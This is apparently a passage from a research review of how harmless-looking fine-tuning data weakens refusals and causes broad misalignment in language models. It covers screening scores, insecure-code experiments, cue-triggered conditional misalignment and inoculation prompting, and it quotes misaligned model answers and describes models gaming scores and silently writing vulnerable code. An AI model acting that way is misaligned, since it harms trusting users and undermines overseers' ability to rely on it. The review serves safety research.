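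The team also trained aggressively, updating all the weights in batches of 20 at the higher learning rate of 0.00005. On GSM8K, the damage was much smaller with batches of 50. Results from the random Alpaca selections had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across runs.

The gradient score worked reasonably well for screening maths data. After fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems, attack success was 53.4% for the highest-ranked problems, 41.0% for random ones and 19.4% for the lowest-ranked. Maths accuracy was 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2% respectively, so choosing the safer problems reduced accuracy only slightly, though 100 problems had taught the model hardly any maths (it scored 18.4% before). The activation score failed on the same data, with attack success of 18.3% for its highest-ranked problems and 47.3% for its lowest-ranked. He and colleagues explain that activations describe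 how the model represents an example, which needn't match how training on it changes the weights.

Hsiung and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning data with the data used for the original safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites them for the finding that similarity between the two can override safety alignment. If so, the risk depends on both datasets, and the same harmless examples could be safe for one developer's model and damaging for another's. Customers would find it hard to check this similarity because developers seldom publish their safety data.

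### Retesting the scores on whole datasets

Useful screening requires ranking a whole dataset, which is harder than picking out the worst 100 examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested several scores by drawing five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest-ranked, and fine-tuning a separate model on each with LoRA. If a score works, attack success should fall from each group to the next. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, fine-tuned on Dolly. The figures are attack success rates, as percentages, on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions.

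| Score | Highest-ranked | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, activations | 9.6 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 25.6 |
| He and colleagues, gradients | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Safety rating of the text | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Drift score | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

Across three models and two datasets, the gradient score from 2024 ordered the groups correctly in one of six cases, and the activation score did so in none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* introduced a drift score, and the two versions of that score together ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 cases.

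An example gets a high drift score if one training step on it would move the model's weights more along a "danger direction" than along a "safety direction". The danger direction is the change in weights from fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers. The safety direction comes from training another copy to prefer safe answers.

The idea came from tracking the weights during harmless fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B and 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and barely moved along the safety direction. The model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. The same small weight change can therefore do much more damage late in training than early. This may explain why scores computed from the released model's weights rank examples poorly. Attack success in the highest-ranked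 group was 38.4% when the drift score was computed at a point where safety responded weakly, compared with 71.3% at a more sensitive point.

The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction from DPO, so they differ in training method as well as in content. This is a possible confound because harmless fine-tuning is also supervised. Some of the drift along the danger direction may reflect what any supervised fine-tuning does to a chat model, such as teaching it to start answering immediately.

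The third row of the table shows results for an existing model that rates how safe a question and answer read, with no information about the model that will be fine-tuned. Across all the settings, the average gap in attack success between its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked groups was 43.8 percentage points, close to the drift score's 49.9. The rating did badly in the middle of the ranking but was good at finding the worst fifth. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to harmless data may therefore come from examples that look unsafe when checked for safety.

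### Compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, make no use of gradients. They took 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the compliant answers. The result is a compliance direction. The score of a training example is

$$\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $v$ is the compliance direction, scaled to length 1, $h(y')$ is the average activation for the answer in the training data and $h(y)$ is the same for the answer that the model would have given by itself. To save computing time, the team approximated $h(y)$ with the activation at the last token of the prompt. If the model's own answer sits at 1.2 along the direction and the training answer at 3.0, the score is 1.8. If the training answer sits at 1.3, the score is only 0.1, and training on it should change the model's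 compliance very little.

Llama-3-8B answered 12.75% of the requests in DirectHarm4 before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, it answered 63.75% if the examples were those ranked highest by the score, 36.75% if they were random and 1.50% if they were ranked lowest. With Dolly, the rates for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples were 91.0% and 2.0%. Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples made the model refuse more than it had originally, possibly because those examples tend to have short factual answers and the model learned to say less. That would also make its harmful answers less useful.

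Screening was less effective when the team used it as a company might, removing the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuning on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca, this cut attack success on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 32.50%, still about three times the original model's 11.00%. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, attack success fell only from 79.0% to 60.0%. The risk seems to be spread through the dataset, with some examples contributing much more than others, because removing a fifth of the data should have prevented most of the loss of refusals if a few bad examples were responsible.

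Brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers were over-represented among the highest-ranked Dolly examples, while classification, extracting information and answering questions from a given text were common among the lowest-ranked. Brainstorming fits the earlier result on lists, since people often answer such questions with a list, but the high ranking of long answers doesn't fit the damage done by maths examples, whose answers in Alpaca are often a single number. Some of the highest-ranked examples were not entirely harmless. One asks how to trick your mother into thinking you are ill so that you can skip school, and the answer explains how to fake a fever.

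### Avoiding gradient conflict

Two gradients conflict if a step that helps the model with one task makes it worse at the other. If harmless data weakens refusals because some examples conflict with the safety training, leaving those examples out should preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on the two versions of it they had trained further to refuse. They fine-tuned each model on either 100 random Alpaca examples or the 100 that conflicted least according to scores from the earlier work.

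For the version with 256 extra safety examples, attack success on HEx-PHI was 83.0% with random examples and 54.2% with the least conflicting ones. Across the three versions and two scores, choosing low-conflict examples helped in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, attack success rose from 63.4% to 70.6%. Attack success never fell below 52% in any version. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is, but ordinary drift is enough to cause it.

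The reduction of 29 percentage points is large, so conflict does seem to matter. The second half of the conclusion is less certain because it depends on how well the score identifies low-conflict examples. Guo and colleagues say their version of the 2024 score measures only similarity to harmful examples, and He and colleagues had found that this version ranks Alpaca badly. The 100 examples it ranked lowest still gave 53.1% attack success, compared with 3.8% after He and colleagues added refusals as a second reference. The examples Guo and colleagues call "least conflicting" may therefore have conflicted quite a lot.

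In other results, some harmless subsets left refusals intact. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield ranked lowest reduced the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.75%. However, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues trained all the weights at a high learning rate for these comparisons. Plausibly, the choice of data matters most when training is gentle, and harsh training damages refusals whichever examples are used.

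### The argument that similarity is not the cause

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* makes a more general objection to using similarity to predict damage. It begins with a simple model in which refusals depend on a small number of directions in the space of weights, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task moves the weights in a random direction. About $d/n$ of that movement affects refusals, where $d$ is the number of sensitive directions and $n$ is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, this is about one part in 8 million. Under this model, unrelated tasks should be safe, and only data resembling the safety data should do harm.

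This is not what experiments find. Maths problems weaken refusals, and tasks that look alike can have very different effects on safety. The paper concludes that the damage depends on the task in a way that similarity doesn't capture, and proposes that the curvature of the loss is responsible. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\theta^*$ the original weights, then after training for a short time $t$ the weights have moved by about

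$$-t\,g(\theta^*)+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*).$$

The first term is the initial direction of training, which may avoid the sensitive directions. The second term describes how that direction bends as the weights move, and it can point towards the sensitive directions. Movement into them then grows with $t^2$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with at least $t^4$ early in training. With $t^4$ growth, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by about 16. Checking an example's gradient before training would miss this, because the problem appears only during training.

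The mathematics assumes that fine-tuning bends towards the sensitive directions, but it doesn't show whether a particular dataset causes this. According to the paper, calculating the second-order term directly still takes too much compute. The lowest-ranked examples in DataShield made models refuse more, so the assumption may not hold for every harmless dataset.

The paper cites He and colleagues' gradient selection as evidence against simple similarity, but gradient matching itself measures similarity, in how examples affect the weights. The evidence undermines only the idea that an example is risky because its text, or the model's representation of its text, resembles harmful or safety data. The activation score's failure on GSM8K is further evidence against that idea. But the drift score's ranking suggests that similarity of effect does predict damage, provided that researchers measure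 it at a suitable point in training.

### The change an example demands

DataShield's score depends on the difference between the training answer and the answer the model would have given anyway. This suggests a third candidate property, besides surface distribution and implied intent. We call it the demanded change, meaning how far an example requires the model to depart from its existing behaviour. The same example can require a large change in one model and almost none in another that already answers that way. More direct evidence came in October 2026, with the finding that harmless examples erode refusals when the model would initially have refused them.

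How much the training data requires a model to change could also explain some results that seem to be about form. If so, rewriting answers as lists did damage because Llama-2 did not usually begin its answers that way, and a model that already answered in bare lists would be damaged less. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the format fixed and varying whether the model already uses it. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless examples that are outliers for the model weaken refusals much more than random ones, which also fits this explanation.

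The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because its direction also matters. Training a model to refuse more also requires a change, but it strengthens refusals. DataShield counts only change along the compliance direction, which may be why it ranks examples well. The scores also transfer between models better than one might expect if everything depended on the individual model. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2 raised attack success for Llama-3-8B to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and drift scores computed with Qwen3-8B ranked the data correctly for Llama-3.1-8B. But chat models behave alike in many ways, so an example that requires a change in one may well require it in another.

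How much an example requires a model to change is also hard to separate from the intent the example implies, because writing vulnerable code without being asked departs further from the model's usual behaviour than writing it at a teacher's request.

### Gradient matching and insecure code

*Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) applies gradient matching to insecure code to explain broad misalignment. The method works here because the dot product isn't specific to refusals. The paper uses misaligned answers to ordinary questions as the reference, instead of harmful answers to harmful requests. The same calculation then estimates whether a training step on a piece of code makes malicious answers more probable.

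The same scoring method can therefore be used to study both weakened refusals and broad misalignment, but the two effects may not have the same explanation. A high score means that an example pushes the weights towards the reference answers. It doesn't show whether this is due to the example's form, its implied intent or the change it requires. A single explanation would require one score to predict both effects, so the examples that most weaken refusals would also have to be the ones that produce malicious answers about marriage or money.

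*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* comes closest to such a test. It measured how strongly fine-tuning moved the weights in the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive. It compared ordinary harmless data, openly harmful data, and two sets of bad advice, on medicine and finance, that are known to cause broad misalignment. When all the weights were trained, the bad advice moved them in these directions about as strongly as the harmful data did, and much more strongly than the ordinary data did. But the paper measured harm by the replies to AdvBench requests, so the result concerns only refusals, even for the data that causes broad misalignment. With LoRA, which much of the insecure-code research uses, there was no clear relation between movement in these directions and harm.

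Comparing the gradients of the silent insecure code with those of the educational control would say more about intent.

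## The same insecure code, requested and unrequested

Comparing the silent insecure code with the educational control is the closest this literature comes to a clean test of implied intent. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the silent version but not after training on the educational one. Two 2026 studies revisited the comparison, one by changing the questions put to the fine-tuned models and the other by measuring the effect of the first training step. Both make the result look less clean than it did at first.

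### The insecure-code dataset

The team built the dataset of 6,000 examples from coding tasks in an earlier project on deliberately backdoored models. They removed every mention of security from the users' requests and paired each request with vulnerable code. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, they also deleted all comments and inspected the variable names. The words "kill" and "exploit" never occur, and "payload" occurs five times, always inside an ordinary function call.

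The cleaning matters to the argument because, if the answers had contained comments about backdoors or victims, the model could have picked up a hostile tone from their wording, and its later talk of enslaving humans would be easier to explain.

On held-out coding tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as its training data had taught it to, while the original model rarely did. The rise in misaligned answers from 0% to 20% was measured on eight hand-picked questions, but the insecure-code models also differed markedly from the controls on two larger public tests. TruthfulQA measures how far a model repeats common human falsehoods, and Machiavelli measures how often it breaks ethical norms in social decisions. A referee suspected that the effect depended on sampling answers at temperature 1, so the team tried lower temperatures and found misaligned answers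 at all of them, with no clear trend.

### The three comparison datasets

The team then trained further models on three other datasets, each of which keeps some features of the insecure code and drops others.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant gives | What the assistant seems to be doing | Similar broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Vulnerable code, no warning | Harming a user who trusts it | Yes |
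| Secure code | The same ordinary code | Safe code | Helping | No |
| Educational control | Vulnerable code, for a legitimate reason | The same vulnerable code | Helping | No |
| Jailbreak fine-tuning | Something harmful, in at least some examples | What the user asked for | Obeying | No |

The secure-code run shows that fine-tuning on 6,000 short programs does not by itself make a model malicious. Betley and colleagues also compared the two datasets during training, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. Every ten updates, they measured the probability of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. For roughly the first 40 updates, the probabilities changed quickly on both datasets. After that, they kept rising in the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. Some of the early change therefore comes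 from fine-tuning on any code, and only the later rise is specific to the vulnerabilities.

The same curves show why stopping training early would not help much. The models started writing insecure code before the two groups differed measurably in alignment, but they kept getting better at it afterwards, so a developer could not simply stop at a point where the model had learned only the task.

The educational control also rules out the explanation that sinister vocabulary in the code caused the effect. One referee wanted to test this with a dataset of harmless code containing such vocabulary. The team answered that the educational dataset contains exactly the same code as the insecure dataset, so any effect of the vocabulary should have appeared in the educational models too, and it did not appear on the standard questions. This is a good answer as long as the standard questions can reveal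 whatever the educational models learned, which later became doubtful.

The team repeated a published jailbreak fine-tuning attack, which trains a model on examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests.

### The double dissociation

The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions. The jailbreak-tuned models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Experimental psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, which a single cause that varies only in strength cannot produce.

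Losing refusals and behaving badly on ordinary questions must depend on at least partly different changes in the model. If fine-tuning did only one kind of damage, in larger or smaller amounts, one of these effects would always appear before the other. If refusals failed first, jailbreak fine-tuning could remove them and leave good behaviour on ordinary questions intact, but no amount of damage would produce the insecure-code model, which keeps its refusals and behaves badly otherwise. If good behaviour on ordinary questions failed first, the insecure-code model would be possible but the jailbroken one would not.

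An experiment on a base model also supports the separation between weakened refusals and broad misalignment. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has had no post-training, so it has no trained refusals to lose. After fine-tuning on code, it answered every question with more code, so the researchers placed each test question inside the source code of a small web application and let the model fill in the reply. In this setting, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and models trained on secure code did not.

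The base-model test needs some caution because it looks so much like the training data. A model might write a harmless list of things to do as ruler of the world and include a command that deletes the whole disk. The team did not want to count that as broad misalignment, since it only repeats the trained habit. They raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained something worse than bad code. The distinction is still blurry, as they admit, and the absolute rates mean little. The comparison between the two training sets is more reliable because both models were tested with the same template.

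One referee argued that the results were unsurprising because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so a narrow dataset could undo refusals everywhere. The team replied that refusals protect against users with bad aims, whereas their models misbehave towards users who want nothing harmful, and that the jailbreak-tuned models behave very differently from the insecure-code ones. The insecure-code models keep most of their refusals, whereas a model that had lost its refusal direction would comply. This is better evidence of separate causes than the difference in behaviour, which doesn't establish them on its own.

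The article's main text gives no separate rates for the control models, so "mostly refuse" and "not the same misalignment" could describe gaps of very different sizes. The jailbreak examples and the insecure code also differ in subject, length, format and the kind of request, as well as in what they imply about the assistant. The comparison therefore shows that refusal erosion and broad misalignment do not always occur together, but not which of these differences is responsible.

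### From the controls to perceived intent

Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning matters, not just the content of the messages. Harmful content can't be sufficient to produce the 20%, because the educational dataset contains exactly as much of it as the silent one, the jailbreak dataset contains harmful answers too, and neither produced that result. In those two datasets, the user asked for the harmful content. The assistant seems to act against the user only in the silent insecure code.

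Training never asks the model about motives, so an explanation based on perceived intent needs a mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes two. In the inference account, the model treats a competently written bad answer as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. It uses its picture of that author for every subject, so revising the picture changes its behaviour everywhere. In the accumulation account, the model has no such picture, and misalignment spreads because updates that help with the narrow task happen to change directions in the weights that also govern unrelated behaviour. Perceived intent fits naturally with the inference account.

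The referees disagreed about how to interpret the educational control. One called the absence of misalignment there a striking result, since it suggests that fine-tuning in effect strengthens the motives that would have produced an answer. Another thought the team was reading too much psychology into the model, and that the teaching requests could be "strong contextual anchors" that override the generalization seen in the more ambiguous insecure-code data.

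If the objection is right, the model may learn much the same bad lesson from both datasets but tie it to teaching requests in one of them. The eight standard questions never mention a class, so they would not reveal the lesson, and the model would look the same as one that had learned nothing bad. The team's reply in the *Peer Review File* cites other datasets, such as bad medical advice, that also cause broad misalignment, and research that found "toxic persona" features inside the affected models. Those findings show that the effect is not confined to code, but they don't explain why a teacher's request prevents it, and the team added no new control to find out.

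There was already reason to take the objection seriously. Betley and colleagues had trained models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger word. More recently, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which a fifth were poisonous, all of them for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model can therefore attach misbehaviour to a context that doesn't excuse it, since fish have no bearing on anyone's motives.

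The recipe data gave the model a reason to tell the contexts apart, because it contained harmless dishes as well as poisoned ones. In the educational control, every user asks for vulnerable code, and no examples show how to answer anyone else. We can't tell from the recipe results whether a model trained on that data would still learn to misbehave only for teachers.

### The re-test with teaching questions

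In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, including four of the original researchers, tested the objection by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the unmodified original datasets. They trained seven copies on the educational control, seven on secure code and four on the silent insecure code, each with a different random seed. They then sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions from every copy.

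The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which repeats the original finding on a newer model. The team then wrapped each question in text that resembles the educational data. In this text, the user says that he is preparing materials for his class, and notes that the answer does not intentionally contain errors and is for legitimate purposes only. With this wrapper, the same models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and much more often on some questions than on others. For example, when asked what it really thinks about women and men, an educational model replied that women belong in the kitchen, whereas without the wrapper it normally replied that people vary more within each group than the stereotypes suggest.

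The secure-code models stayed near zero with and without the wrapper, so the wrapper does not provoke bad answers from every fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The judges also discarded every answer that contained code, so insecure programs did not inflate the figure. The bad answers were not what the user asked for either, since the note says he wants no errors. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, meaning broad misalignment that appears only when the test prompt resembles the training context.

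The result refutes the simple version of the original claim, that a legitimate request makes insecure code harmless to learn from, but the request still makes a difference. Betley and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 gives misaligned answers to the standard questions about half of the time after training on the unrequested insecure code. The educational models misbehaved about a seventh as often, even with the wrapper. The teacher's request removed the effect from ordinary conversation and greatly reduced it elsewhere.

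The educational control still holds up for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, which hardly showed the effect. Its six educational copies gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the classroom wrapper and 0.4% when each question was placed inside a coding template. The copies trained on the silent code became more misaligned under both, consistent with the earlier observation that code-like test prompts bring out more of the behaviour. GPT-4.1 is more susceptible to insecure code in general, which may partly explain the difference between the models. But if GPT-4o's educational rate had been the same proportion of its 20% silent-code rate as GPT-4.1's was, it would have been nearer 3%. Nobody has explained the remaining difference.

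It is also unclear which part of the wrapper brings out the bad answers. Besides the class and the legitimate purpose, it contains a placeholder for the answer, as in a code-completion template. The educational GPT-4.1 models also became clearly more misaligned on the question about gender roles with the coding template, which mentions no class. The template may resemble the coding tasks closely enough to bring out some of the bad answers by itself.

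Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning can lower the training loss either by changing the model's behaviour in general or by teaching it to behave a certain way when certain cues are present. On this account, the educational request reduces the general change but leaves some of the cue-dependent behaviour. The hypothesis fits their results, but it doesn't settle whether the cue-dependent behaviour comes from malice that the model has inferred.

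The 7.1% may have a more innocent explanation. Every teacher in the training data wants a flawed example to show students. The model could have learned that people preparing classes want bad examples, and so supplied a bad example of an opinion about women. In that case, the assistant's implied intent would still be to help. The note about errors is meant to rule this out, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of such requests might give one sentence little weight. Testing wrappers that mention a class and state explicitly that the answer will serve as good advice for real people would better indicate which explanation is right.

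### Writing insecure code without being asked

Indirect evidence suggests that models trained with the educational control still write insecure code when the request doesn't mention teaching, and so have not tied everything they learned to teaching requests. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained models on insecure code with an added instruction that asks for bad behaviour, and removed the instruction at test time. These models seldom gave misaligned answers to general questions, but they still wrote insecure code. The paper reports similar patterns for models trained with the educational control.

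If so, the habit of writing insecure code and the broad misalignment generalize differently from the same examples. An educational model may well give vulnerable code to a user who asks for a file-copying function and never requested a vulnerability, yet it answers a question about marriage sensibly. This fits better with the view that the request changes what the model learns, so that it learns to write insecure code without also learning to be hostile. It counts against the idea that the teaching context only keeps what the model learned from appearing elsewhere, because that would hold back the insecure code too.

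However, a company's model could behave well on the standard questions and still give customers dangerous software.

### The first training step

All of these tests evaluate finished models. Nadaf asked whether the two datasets already push a model in different directions at the first training update. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 14 billion weights.

The measurement starts from pairs of ready-made answers to ordinary questions. For a question $q$ there is a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length, and the margin is

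$$M = \log p(a^+ \mid q) - \log p(a^- \mid q).$$

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more probable relative to the aligned one. Nadaf's training uses Adam, a standard method for updating weights, whose first step moves every trainable weight by the same amount and takes only the direction, up or down, from the gradient. For a dataset $D$ with loss $L_D$, the first step therefore has the direction

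$$u_D = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D),$$

and the score of the dataset on one question is the dot product $\langle \nabla M, u_D \rangle$. A positive score means that the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

For example, a model might have three weights and a margin gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the first step on insecure code raises the first weight, lowers the second and raises the third, its score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the first step on the educational version differs only in lowering the third weight, its score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. Both steps push the model toward the misaligned answer, but the step on the unrequested insecure code pushes it further.

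The real difference had the same sign but was much smaller. Across 75 groups of related questions, the silent code scored higher than the educational version in 69% of them, and the average gap was about 7% of the score the two share. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the questions that the silent code moved most were also the ones that the educational code moved most.

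The results for other kinds of text are harder to reconcile with the idea that the score measures malice. Measured as a cosine, so that the sizes are comparable, the first step on insecure code scored 0.0192. Ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233, higher than either version of the code. A scrambled control, which keeps the insecure tokens but breaks the link between requests and answers, scored 0.0316. A random direction scored almost zero. Any real text apparently moves this model towards the misaligned answers at the first step, and Nadaf does not claim to know why. The early changes that Betley and colleagues saw in models training on secure code could have a similar cause, though they used a different model and different measures.

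Nadaf also measured the total change in the weights of three published, broadly misaligned models, which other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. That change pointed towards misaligned answers five to seven times less than the first step on insecure code did, and less than a first step on harmless chat. A high first-step score is clearly not enough to make a model malicious. The paired comparison supports only the narrower claim that, with the code held fixed, removing the educational request tilts the first step slightly further towards misaligned answers.

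Nadaf then continued training for up to 375 updates and measured the margin at six checkpoints. The first-step scores predicted fairly well on which questions the margin would move (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80), but mostly because it moves more easily on some questions than on others. Both datasets, including the educational control, raised the margin on average.

The judged answers showed no more misalignment after training on silent insecure code than after training on the educational control. Out of 400 answers from each model, the original model gave no misaligned ones, the models trained on silent insecure code gave about 7 to 21 (1.8% to 5.2%), and those trained on the educational control gave about 18 to 32 (4.5% to 8.0%). If anything, the educational models were worse.

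These results fail to reproduce the original contrast, but they are weak evidence against it. At this size the silent code produced little broad misalignment, so the educational request had little to reduce, and the counts are small. The judge was a compressed open-weight model that gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a rate can depend on how often it picked a score just below the threshold. Most importantly, all the results come from one model, trained with one method. They are a reason not to assume that the educational request protects every model, but they don't overturn the much larger contrast in GPT-4o.

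### What the pair establishes, and the missing control

GPT-4o had a 20% misalignment rate after fine-tuning on insecure code given to unsuspecting users. The rate was almost zero when users in the training data had asked for vulnerable code and received the same answers, even when the test questions mimicked those requests. The content of the answers therefore cannot determine broad misalignment by itself. The result also holds for GPT-4.1 in ordinary conversation, but only partly when the test prompt resembles the training data. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it appears only as a small difference at the start of training.

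The claim that intent explains the difference is an interpretation. The educational messages ask for a vulnerability, give a good reason for wanting it, mention classes and students, and are longer than the originals. Because they ask for vulnerable code, the model also has to change less to produce it. Any of these could matter, and the two datasets differ in all of them at once.

The most useful addition would be a third version with the same 6,000 answers, in which each user adds a remark as long as the teacher's explanation that neither gives a purpose nor asks for insecure code. For example, a user might say that he is on a train and his battery is running low. The remarks should vary as much as the teachers' explanations do, because a model could more easily learn a fixed sentence as a cue. If implied intent explains the difference, these models should be about as misaligned on the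 standard questions as those trained on the version without explanations, since the assistant is still harming a user who trusts it. If they behaved well on those questions but misbehaved when a user added a similar remark, the extra words would be acting as a trigger, and the educational result would need another explanation.

The closest existing test comes from Tan and colleagues. The instructions they added to the insecure-code data included one describing the assistant as often writing code with a subtle error, and a similarly worded placebo stating only that users often ask for code. The description prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the placebo did not. Added text alone is evidently not enough, which suggests that its meaning plays a role. But this tests the effect of the length and presence of extra words only roughly, because it used a fixed instruction to the assistant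 before the conversation rather than varied remarks by the user.

The placebo experiment also suggests a problem with the word "intent", because the instruction that worked announces the errors without giving a legitimate reason for them. The request for vulnerable code may therefore be enough to prevent broad misalignment, even without the teacher's good purpose. Testing this would take one version of the dataset in which the user asks for vulnerable code and gives no reason, and another in which he gives a bad one, such as wanting to break into his employer's server. The version with the bad reason would be a form of jailbreak fine-tuning with the same code. If the original reading of the controls is right, models trained on that version should answer more harmful requests but still give decent advice to a user who says she has had enough of her husband.

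## Training prompts that ask for the bad behaviour

The educational control changed the requests in many ways at once, because every teacher in it explains himself differently. Inoculation prompting changes much less. Researchers take a dataset whose answers show some unwanted behaviour and add one instruction to the start of each training prompt, leaving the requests and answers unchanged. The instruction asks for the behaviour or describes the assistant as prone to it. They fine-tune one model on this data and another on the same data without the instruction, then test both on ordinary questions without it. Any consistent difference between the two models must come from the added instruction.

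Tan and colleagues tried the method on two harmless habits. They rewrote the answers to GSM8K maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and dropped the capitals. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the copy trained with the instruction about capitals gave Spanish answers in normal type 96% of the time under one neutral test prompt, against 0% for the copy trained without either instruction. The copy trained with the instruction about Spanish gave English answers in capitals 75% of the time under that test prompt and 35% under another, so the choice of neutral test prompt also affects the result.

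### Explaining away, with invented numbers

Asking for bad behaviour in training prompts can produce a better-behaved model. The usual explanation, the inference account, is that the model treats each training answer as evidence about its author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, applies this account to the Assistant, the character that post-training selects from the many a model learns to imitate in pre-training. On this account, fine-tuning on an answer makes the Assistant more like the characters who would give that answer to that request.

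A small Bayesian calculation shows how the request could matter. It is an illustration, and no one has measured these quantities in a model. Suppose the starting chance that the assistant is malicious is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio once for each example:

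$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\prod_{i}\frac{p(a_i\mid u_i,M)}{p(a_i\mid u_i,H)},$$

where $M$ is the malicious assistant, $H$ the helpful one, and $D$ the training examples, each with a request $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$. The first example moves the odds to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%. The second moves them to 100 to 99, or about 50%. If the users had asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one. The ratio would be 1, and the chance would stay at 1% however many examples followed.

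The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" can work in the same way. Under that instruction, a helpful assistant playing the part would write insecure code, and so would an assistant that is malicious anyway, so the code doesn't help to tell them apart. This fails if the helpful assistant would refuse the part. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such instructions often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment before fine-tuning, possibly because the models declined harmful requests. For those models, the training answers remain surprising even with the instruction. Instructions that already bring out the behaviour should therefore inoculate best. *Inoculation Adapters* credits this finding to Wichers and colleagues (2025), who worked on the technique at the same time as Tan's group.

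The calculation gets the direction of the effect right but not its size, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't add up evidence this neatly. A third unrequested example would raise the chance of malice to 91%, and 6,000 would make it nearly certain, whereas GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 20% of the time. The calculation is also far too sensitive to small differences. If a malicious assistant were only 1% more likely than a helpful one to supply the requested code, perhaps because helpful assistants sometimes add a warning, about 460 examples would bring the chance of malice to 50%.

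Tan and colleagues also describe the mechanism without referring to characters. When an instruction makes the answers less surprising, the model has to change less to fit them, so there is less pressure to change how it behaves in general.

### Which instructions work

Tan's group tested the "malicious, evil" instruction on three datasets that cause broad misalignment in GPT-4.1: the insecure code, a set of harmless tasks in which the assistant games the scoring, and a set of unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction almost eliminated broad misalignment on all three. It also greatly reduced broad misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had become less misaligned to begin with. The near-zero rates come from a stricter test than usual, because the group counted any answer with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, while most studies use 30.

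Inoculated models kept the narrow habits they were trained on. They still wrote insecure code, expressed odd tastes and gamed the scoring on tasks like those in training, although they cheated much less on realistic coding problems. Inoculation did not improve refusals. On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, inoculated insecure-code models gave slightly more harmful answers than uninoculated ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected inoculation to weaken refusals somewhat, reasoning that the model was learning to comply with its instructions. Models trained on insecure code keep most of their refusals even without inoculation, so this was a weak test of whether the instruction could protect them.

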